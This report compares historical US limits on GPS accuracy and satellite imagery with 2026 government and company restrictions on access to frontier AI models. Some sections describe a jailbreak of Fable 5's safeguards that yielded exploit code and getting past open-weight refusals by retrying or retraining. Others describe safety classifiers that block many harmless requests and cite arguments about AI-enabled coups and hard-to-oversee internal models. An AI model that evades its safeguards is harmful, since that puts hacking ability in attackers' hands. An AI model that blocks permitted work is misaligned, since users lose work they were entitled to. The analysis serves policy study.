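The total is very uncertain. The researchers called it a rough order of magnitude and gave a range from $903 billion to $1.8 trillion. Half of it, $686 billion, is the benefit to telecommunications. This estimate assumes that 4G phone networks could not have developed without GPS, and it is based on what consumers would pay for faster connections. A second method, based on what phone companies paid for radio frequencies, gave only $81 billion. Using that figure would cut the total to about $750 billion, below the study's own range.

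Little of this total can be credited to the decision to end SA in 2000, because it measures the benefits of GPS against having no civilian GPS at all. Measuring the effect of that decision would require a comparison with a country whose GPS was still accurate to 100 metres, which would have had many of the same benefits.

Telecommunications is the clearest example. Phone networks use GPS as a clock, and Pace and colleagues reported that even with SA on, the civilian signal's time was accurate to within 0.34 microseconds 95 percent of the time. Most of the 4G standards listed in the RTI study allow errors of 1 to 10 microseconds. Some reference clocks in the core of a network need to be accurate to 0.1 microseconds, but they do not move, so they can average the signal over long periods to remove much of the error. The half of the $1.4 trillion that comes from telecommunications would therefore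 probably exist even if SA had never ended.

Surveyors and offshore drillers also gained little from the end of SA, because they need more accuracy than the plain signal gives even without it and would have used corrections anyway. O'Connor and colleagues found that corrected GPS was good enough for most offshore work by the mid-1990s, and wrote that the end of SA, "while important, was not game changing".

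That leaves about $560 billion, mostly from vehicle fleets and phones. Without corrections, SA would have been a serious problem for these uses, because an error of 100 metres can put a van on the wrong street. But about 90 percent of all the benefits came after 2010. By then the Federal Aviation Administration's system had been broadcasting free corrections for seven years, and phones could have received corrections over their own networks. If SA had continued, manufacturers would probably have built these corrections into ordinary devices, making them somewhat more expensive and less reliable. The value of ending SA is closer to the value of avoiding those drawbacks than to the full $560 billion.

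The study was not designed to estimate that cost, and one passage even dates the end of SA to the mid-1990s. *The Economic Benefits of Global Positioning Systems (GPS)* (O'Connor, 2025), a later journal version, covers the same years and makes the same comparison.

In 1995, Pace and colleagues were unsure whether turning SA off would help the industry much. They thought falling prices were doing more than better accuracy to increase receiver sales. This view came partly from Charles Trimble, whose company made GPS equipment, including the differential equipment that SA helped to sell. SA also caused distrust of GPS abroad, and none of these studies includes a dollar estimate of that harm.

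### Sales that imagery companies lost

GeoEye, DigitalGlobe and later the Commerce Department all argued that strict limits hurt the American industry, but all three had an interest in saying so. The companies wanted looser limits, and the department was defending its own new rules and is also responsible for promoting the industry. Their statements include no figure for lost sales.

The general limit probably sent few customers to foreign companies before 2014, because Airbus's images were no sharper. GeoEye's accounts also suggest that any loss was modest. Foreign customers provided 27 percent of its revenue in 2009. If they would have spent a quarter more without the limit, the company's total revenue would have been only about 7 percent higher.

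As long as no foreign company sold sharper images than the limit allowed, the limit mainly hurt customers, who could not buy such images from anyone. Comparing American and foreign sales does not capture this loss.

The argument that American companies lost sales is stronger where foreign companies clearly offered sharper images, as they did for Israel from 2012 to 2020 and for radar before 2020. The archaeologists who had studied the market thought American companies had little to gain from a looser limit on images of Israel. American radar companies may have lost more, since Umbra evidently had sharper images ready to sell when its limit ended in 2023.

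## How has the US government restricted access to frontier AI models?

At the start of 2026, AI companies decided for themselves who could use their frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. By the end of June, the US government had forced one such model offline, approved the customers for another and asked for limits on a third. Officials worried mainly that the models could help attackers break into computer systems.

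### Anthropic's own limit in April

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, restricted access before the government did. In April it released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners, through Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, an ability that can help defenders repair them but can also help attackers break in. Anthropic warned that hackers could turn the model into a weapon, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

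Its main rival, OpenAI, made its security tools more widely available, letting thousands of verified developers use them. But it offered its most specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, first to people who defend critical infrastructure, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*.

The government still played a small part. In early May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Officials could examine the models early but had no say over which customers got them.

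Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a national security risk, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued. This dispute makes it harder to judge the government's motives in what followed.

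### The executive order of 2 June

Trump set up a vetting process in an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) identifies with a classified test of how well a model can attack or defend computers. The process has four stages:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model in development is likely to qualify.
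2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model next.
4. The developer releases the model more widely.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. A draft in May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

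Developers do not have to take part, and the order rules out using the process to create a mandatory licence for new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless argues that the classified tests and the review period amount to more than the word "voluntary" suggests. Ten days later the government used a different law to impose a mandatory restriction.

### The directive of 12 June

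On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. They differed mainly in their safeguards. Fable 5 had classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block the model when a user seems to want help with a cyberattack. Anthropic made the classifiers strict enough to block many harmless requests, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so approved defenders could use more of the model's ability.

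On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied inside the United States as well as abroad, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner in the country as an export.

Officially, Americans could keep using both models. But as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone three days after Fable 5 became public.

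Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), also based on a copy of the letter, reports that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be accurate if he named a danger without offering evidence that these two models had increased it.

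### The evidence about Fable 5

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the single exploit could write the same code. If Anthropic is right, blocking Fable 5 did not keep that capability from anyone.

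Anthropic had an interest in this result, but some outside experts supported it. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters he had found no risk beyond those that other public models also pose. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

The administration said that Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. A better argument for the government than the Amazon report itself is that a small jailbreak may be a sign of worse ones to come. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*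 (2026) that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, though nobody had found one for Fable 5.

Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, companies would have to stop releasing new models, since no company can yet prevent such jailbreaks. It did want Congress to give officials the authority to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts, but said this order did not meet that standard.

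### Doubts about the legal power

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert on export controls told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

It is unclear whether the law covers what Anthropic's customers do. When someone uses Claude, the model stays in a data centre, and only the user's questions and the model's answers travel. The experts told Reuters that export rules do not generally control this kind of remote access. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise says the new step is the attempt to control mere use of a model.

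*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, also treats the controls as unprecedented. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), an 18 June congressional letter to Lutnick, warned that an action against one company's model raised questions for the whole American AI industry.

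The letter to Anthropic threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the company had a strong reason to comply before contesting it. Anthropic could also restore access to its models sooner by satisfying officials than by winning a case about what counts as an export.

### Approved customers only

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5. In a second letter, he exempted a list of named organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

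Fatimah (2026) reports in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that more than 100 companies and institutions were to get the model. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

Fable 5 stayed offline. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, even though the government had acted because of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. This order makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, since they could check a list of organisations but not the public.

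The same day, OpenAI announced a new family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). At the government's request, it limited all three to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI had not named any of the roughly 20 customers. It said only that it had shared their participation with the government, while the Associated Press reported that the administration had approved them. OpenAI's description would also be accurate if the company had chosen the customers and the government had not objected.

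OpenAI's tests gave only limited support for the request. Sol found bugs in the software underlying Chrome and Firefox, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol did not reach its "Critical" level of cyber risk, though it acknowledged that tests can't cover every way of combining a model with other tools. The case for restricting Terra was even weaker, since OpenAI described it as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public, at half the price.

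OpenAI agreed to the limits but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected to the arrangements for both companies, saying that political appointees were choosing companies one by one, with no law or oversight. The June order had promised a standard process, but the government had not finished designing it.

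### How long the restrictions lasted

The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and other press accounts put the outage at two weeks. The dates give a longer period for Fable 5:

12 June to 1 July = 19 days

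The controls themselves lasted 18 days. In the 22 days after its launch, the public could use Fable 5 for only the first three.

| Model | Restriction | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic chose the users | Early April | Anthropic released Fable 5, a newer model for the public, on 9 June | About 9 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | Nobody could use it | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days |
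| Claude Mythos 5, for organisations on the government's list | They lost access or could not yet have it | 12 June | Approval on 26 June | 14 days |
| Claude Mythos 5, for the public | Never on general release | 9 June | No planned end | Open-ended |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | About 20 customers | 26 June | OpenAI promised wider access "in the coming weeks" | Weeks, by OpenAI's plan |

The length of the wait for GPT-5.6 is the least certain, because OpenAI's announcement gave no date for general release. The nine weeks listed for Mythos Preview are the wait for a comparable public model, not for Mythos Preview itself.

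Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Blocked requests now go to the older Opus 4.8. This arrangement is the closest AI has come to the two grades of GPS, because a Fable 5 user who asks for help with a sensitive security task may get a weaker model's answer, while an approved Mythos 5 user gets the stronger model's.

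### The July reports and the White House's denial

On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to decide which companies could have the newest models. One said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner selected for future releases. That would affect Anthropic's Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the claim the next day but relied on CNBC's reporting, so it is not independent confirmation.

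The approvals would reportedly go through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the administration had launched that week. The June order had called for a clearinghouse to help companies and agencies find software flaws and distribute fixes. That part of the order gives it no role in choosing a model's customers, so the arrangement CNBC's source described would considerably expand its job.

A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official told CNBC that tests and meetings were voluntary and that companies alone decided when to release a model and to whom.

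From 12 to 30 June, however, Anthropic could not legally give a foreigner either model without a licence, and Lutnick decided which organisations were exempt. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The denial may be more accurate about later releases. The claim that the government controlled those rests on CNBC's anonymous sources, and a company might follow an official's suggestion without being ordered to. Anthropic had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the Commerce Department, so even a polite request would have put some pressure on it.

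David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, voiced both sides of the official argument. In June he said there was "some truth" in Anthropic's warning about Mythos and blamed the company for alarming Washington. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that nearly matched the American ones, he warned that the United States could lose the AI race if it slowed itself down with rules.

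### A confidential framework and a voluntary accord

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary process. The White House announced on 3 August that the design was finished, but did not publish the document, the measures it would use to judge models or the date when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

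Twenty-eight organisations signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might have to keep some details secret, but argued that a process known only to the largest AI companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage and could help the large companies shape the rules in their own favour. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the White House's claim that companies make the final decision.

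On 29 September, Trump and the heads of AI companies agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Their four-point plan centres on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

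The accord mainly covers how companies supervise their own models and does not reserve any model for the government. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an invitation to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. The accord could still become stricter, because the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). On 3 December it said the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

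### Who can use the strongest models in December 2026

The public can now use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, the strongest models on general release. All are newer than the models the government restricted in June. The leading companies have stronger models they have not released.

People sometimes call all limited models "government-only AI", but who may use a model and who decides can differ a good deal.

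| Who may use the model | What the record of 2026 shows |
|---|---|
| Only the government | No named frontier model. The June order allows a temporary version, up to 30 days of government access before outside partners get a model |
| Users the government approves | Mythos 5 from 26 June, under Lutnick's letter, and GPT-5.6 during its preview, according to the Associated Press |
| Only the company that made it | Models in development, and stronger models that the leading companies have not released |

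Mythos Preview does not fit any of these rows, because in April Anthropic shared it with partners that it had picked itself.

The best-documented restriction is limiting a model to approved users, because Lutnick put the arrangement for Mythos 5 in writing. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it had government approval to supply Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations, and it was still working with officials to add other partners in the US and abroad. The lifting of export controls had removed the licence requirement, but the government still influenced who could receive the model.

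No company statement or government text from these months describes a frontier model that only the government may use. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a secret model might leave no public trace. But in the one case where the government's control over a model is well documented, the government's own access was incomplete. Nextgov, which published Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), reported in June that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 because of the government's dispute with Anthropic.

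Companies keep every new model to themselves for at least a short time while they test it, though they may give the government access during that period. On 30 June Anthropic promised officials earlier access to any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, along with staff to help them test it and computing power for their research. Officials who accept would see such a model before the public does, but Anthropic offered the access for testing models and their safeguards, and the company would still have the model.

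## Do the causes that ended the older restrictions apply to AI?

Four conditions might explain why the United States relaxed its restrictions on GPS and satellite images: foreign suppliers offered an equal product, users recovered the quality the government withheld, officials found a narrower way to deny enemies access, or companies wanted something better to sell. The table shows which were present each time. Its last row covers a new restriction, Planet's withholding of images in 2026.

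| Case | Equal foreign product | Users recovered the quality | Narrower way to deny enemies | Commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability off, 2000 | No: GLONASS was only a supplement, and Galileo only a plan | Yes: differential GPS | Yes: regional jamming | Yes |
| General image limit moved to 0.25 m, 2014 | Not yet, only forecast | No | Yes: shutter control | Yes |
| General image limits dropped, 2020 | Yes, for most systems | No | Yes: shutter control | Yes |
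| Limit for Israel moved to 0.4 m, 2020 | Yes, for about eight years | No | Yes: shutter control | Weak |
| Radar limits dropped, 2023 | Roughly | No | Yes: limits on under 1% of the Earth's surface | Yes |
| Middle East images withheld, 2026 | Equally sharp, but less frequent | Partly, from coarse European images | Yes, but unused: a formal order or a short delay | Yes, but the government was also the largest customer |

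A "yes" means only that the condition was present, and it may not have caused the change. Companies had accepted shutter control in their licences for years, so their acceptance can't explain why a limit changed in a particular year. The government eased restrictions in 2000 and 2014 before an equal foreign product existed, so that condition wasn't necessary. In 2026 all four conditions were present to some degree, but Planet still withheld its images for about three months.

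The table has only six cases, and they are not independent. Five concern one industry and involve many of the same companies and departments. The two changes of 2020 took effect a day apart, and the radar change followed from a time limit in the 2020 rules. The table also omits restrictions that the government never lifted, such as the encryption of military GPS. Readers can use it for ideas about what to look for in AI, but not to estimate the odds that a restriction will end.

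### How far behind the open models are

The closest AI equivalent of a foreign satellite is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The strongest ones are Chinese. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 became the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a broad index of AI ability (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the meantime. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

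Other measures give longer lags. On an index from the research group Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. They are further behind in hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. An older comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, but only four to six months on public ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public tests may understate the lag.

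In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a more detailed test of hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave the models 70 short tasks and a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps to take over and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months before it. On the network, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. For most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the open models were catching up. But the institute warned that they might not repeat the leap that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

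All these lags are far shorter than those in satellite imagery. DigitalGlobe could sell sharper images than any foreign company for nearly seven years, and the government took 13 months to decide on its request. An AI licensing office that took that long would usually decide after an open model had caught up.

A foreign model with published weights is also harder to withdraw than a foreign satellite image service. A company such as Airbus or ICEYE can refuse a customer, either by choice or because its government orders it to. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them to their own computers, and nobody can recall those copies.

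But foreign developers may also hold something back themselves. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into an attack, before releasing the weights. A foreign model can therefore nearly match American models overall and still be a poor substitute for them in the ability that worried Washington. Similarly, India's Cartosat-3 satellite took very sharp images, but ordinary buyers could not easily get them.

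Other Chinese models can already do some of this work. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It worked backwards from fixes that Firefox's developers had written but not yet sent to users. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because a fix shows where the flaw is, but it is still a serious ability, and anyone with enough computing power can have it.

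Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that governments could no longer keep such abilities from attackers. That claim is too strong if a restriction only has to delay attackers. AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders who have the best closed models can prepare. Four to seven months is long enough to repair many flaws, but not to replace old equipment in hospitals or power stations.

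### Turning a lag into a difference in ability

A lag in months doesn't show how much better the leading model is. One way to estimate this uses the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the testing organisation METR, found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A model that trails by a given lag should then fall short by a factor of

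2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)

The leading model can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as a rival three months behind can, and about 3.8 times as long as a rival seven months behind can. If the leading model can complete 27-hour tasks, the longest that METR reports for public models, those rivals could complete tasks of about 15 hours and 7 hours.

These figures are illustrative, because they combine lags from one set of tests with a growth rate from another and assume that open models improve along the same path as closed ones. METR's tasks are also mostly software problems whose answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

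Ordinary work also seems to be harder for the models than the tests are. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the leader and the follower both fall short by the same proportion, the ratio between their horizons stays the same, but nobody has shown that they do. Finishing a task 1.8 times as long may also be worth a great deal in one job and almost nothing in another.

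### Recovering what a company withholds

GPS users could measure and remove the error that Selective Availability (SA) added, but image buyers could not restore the detail lost in resampling. Users may or may not be able to undo an AI restriction, depending on how it works.

Claude Fable 5 resembled the degraded GPS signal, because its safeguards blocked an ability the model still had, and a successful jailbreak could bring some of it out. Open-weight models are easier to unlock, because a user with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse. With some models, this is hardly necessary. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and risky biology tasks in a nonprofit's evaluation.

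If a company never releases a model, outsiders have nothing to unlock, but they can give a weaker model more attempts. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one attempt with the first would therefore buy about 44 with the second. Suppose that the cheap model has only a 5 percent chance of solving some harder task, and that its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of the 44 succeeds is

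1 − 0.95^44 = about 90 percent

The 5 percent figure is invented, and the method fails if the real chance is zero. It also requires an easy way to recognise the right answer. Hackers have one, because an exploit either works or doesn't, but a military plan or a research strategy is harder to test. Repeated attempts can therefore replace some of the withheld ability in hacking, but much less in work that depends on judgement.

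### Denying a model to particular people

The Pentagon gave up Selective Availability (SA) once it could jam GPS in one region. AI companies can also restrict access more narrowly, by checking who a user is or by screening requests and blocking dangerous ones.

The events of June 2026 suggest that these tools matter for AI too. An order aimed at foreigners shut out everyone, much as SA had, because there was no reliable way to check nationality. Fable 5 returned with a better filter, but Anthropic had also made promises to officials by then, so the filter may not have been decisive.

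Filters also block many harmless requests when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are malicious, and that a filter stops 99 percent of those but also 1 percent of harmless ones. It blocks 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless. These rates are invented, but the problem is real and explains why companies would rather let known defenders through than tighten the filter for everybody.

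Unlike a jammer, a filter on one company's AI service can't stop an enemy who changes suppliers. One jammer can block the civilian signals of several satellite systems, but Anthropic's filter works only on Anthropic's service. A hacker it blocks can download GLM-5.3, and no government can remotely switch off the downloaded copy. The narrower tools therefore make it safer to release a closed model, but they can't keep hacking ability from a determined enemy.

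### When selling is worth more than keeping

Commercial pressure is probably stronger in AI than it was in imagery, because leads are so short. The 19 days Fable 5 was offline would use up a fifth of a 93-day lead, and the 30 days of government access that the June order allows would use up about a third.

The alternatives have also become much closer in quality. In a composite of several tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, the open model Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the open model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o. Open models are also usually cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. A customer who can't get the best American model can now switch with little drop in quality, and the American company loses the sale.

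This pressure favours release only while selling a model is the best use of it. GeoEye gained nothing by keeping a sharp photograph in its archive. An AI company can use an unreleased model for its own research, and if that helps it build the next model sooner, it may prefer to keep the model to itself for a while. It also has a limited number of chips, and it can't rent out the ones its researchers are using.

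### A lead that outsiders cannot measure

The government published SA's limits, and anyone with a receiver at a surveyed point could check them. GeoEye published the resolution of both grades of its images. Critics could therefore cite actual figures when arguing about how much better the reserved versions were.

Outsiders may not know that an unreleased AI model exists. As Raschka acknowledges, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the published lags may understate their lead. Suppose a company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it three months after release. The company then has a six-month lead, which at METR's growth rate is a factor of about 3.2, compared with 1.8 for the three months after release alone.

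Inviting outside experts in helps only partly. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had unusually deep access and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. That is a reasonable commercial motive, but readers must take much of the result on trust, as with the Pentagon's test of regional denial in 2000.

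### A lead that might grow

Unlike a satellite, an AI model may do part of the work of designing its successor, so a company with a better model could widen its lead over its rivals. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase.

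Suppose that a rival would need three months to reach the leader's present level, and that from now on the leader improves at twice the rival's pace. After a year, the rival would need

3 + (2 − 1) × 12 = 15 months

At 1.3 times the rival's pace, the answer is 6.6 months, and at 3 times it is 27 months. The calculation assumes that the rival does not speed up. But rivals can use open models and closed models sold to the public, so they may speed up too, a little later. METR's figure also compares the present with the past, not one company with another.

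So far the public record gives little sign of a growing lead. AISI measured a shorter lag in mid-2026 than in 2025, even though progress had become faster. But when progress accelerates, the same lag in months means a larger difference in ability. If the pace has doubled, four months now bring as much progress as eight did before. None of these measurements includes private models, where a growing lead would appear first.

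People who have studied METR's report disagree about what comes next. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, though the company had said only that it might do so soon. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

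Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the METR report makes it much more likely that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then keep accelerating. Better models supply more research labour, but turning that labour into results takes experiments, which need computing power. A doubling of speed without a visible bottleneck rules out the view that computing power was already the main obstacle, but it could become one later. A shortage of chips would slow the leader and give others time to catch up.

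### Cheap to copy, expensive to run

Once a GPS satellite is in orbit, another million receivers cost its operator nothing. A model's weights are just as easy to copy, but every answer takes computing power. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier. At half a byte per parameter, the weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so a user needs at least eight AI chips with 192 gigabytes each to run the model.

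Three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines.

Computing power is also very unevenly distributed. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Porteous and Kaplan, comparing AI with GPS, wrote that AI has no single chokepoint. Chips come closest, but they leak too. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Stewart also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology,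 so the same chips can do more each year.

Because computing power is scarce, AI could have a kind of reserved tier that GPS and imagery never had. If two groups have the same open model, the one with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many copies, or let each copy work for longer. A government with much more computing power than a rival could therefore keep a large advantage even after the rival has matched its best model.

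### Whether a few months matter

In the essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a lead in AI models is worth much less than it seems. They distinguish between inventing a better method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and because hospitals, banks and armies have good reasons to be careful. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to rearrange the buildings around electric motors.

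If adoption takes years and rivals catch up in months, the holder of an exclusive model will rarely gain much before others have one like it. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose attempts to restrict AI to a few organisations. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on organisations that may fail. They prefer resilience, which means spreading defences widely so that no single attack or mistake does lasting damage. In cybersecurity, defenders would get good tools instead of relying on attempts to keep tools from every attacker.

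Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the opposite case in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, and soldiers or officials could refuse. AI that replaces those people would remove this check. One of the main dangers the report describes is exclusive access, in which a few leaders of a company or government control AI systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

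Slow adoption is a weak answer to this argument, because a coup needs only one small group that is ready to use the system, not a change across the whole economy, and it may be over in days. A lead of a few months could be enough. But the lead would have to be in the abilities a coup requires, and being able to hack a ministry's computers doesn't make a group able to govern a country. The danger grows if armies hand real decisions and weapons to AI, a factor that the evidence about model lags can't measure.

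In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) add that the first user of a powerful model may be the company that built it. They describe internally used systems as the ones the AI research community can see into and understand least, and warn that existing rules may not clearly cover them. Internal use also avoids most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because a company's own programmers can start using a model the same day, while a cautious hospital would have to be persuaded to adopt it. The disagreement between the two sides is therefore most useful when it concerns AI research itself, where adoption is fastest and a lead might help a company extend it.

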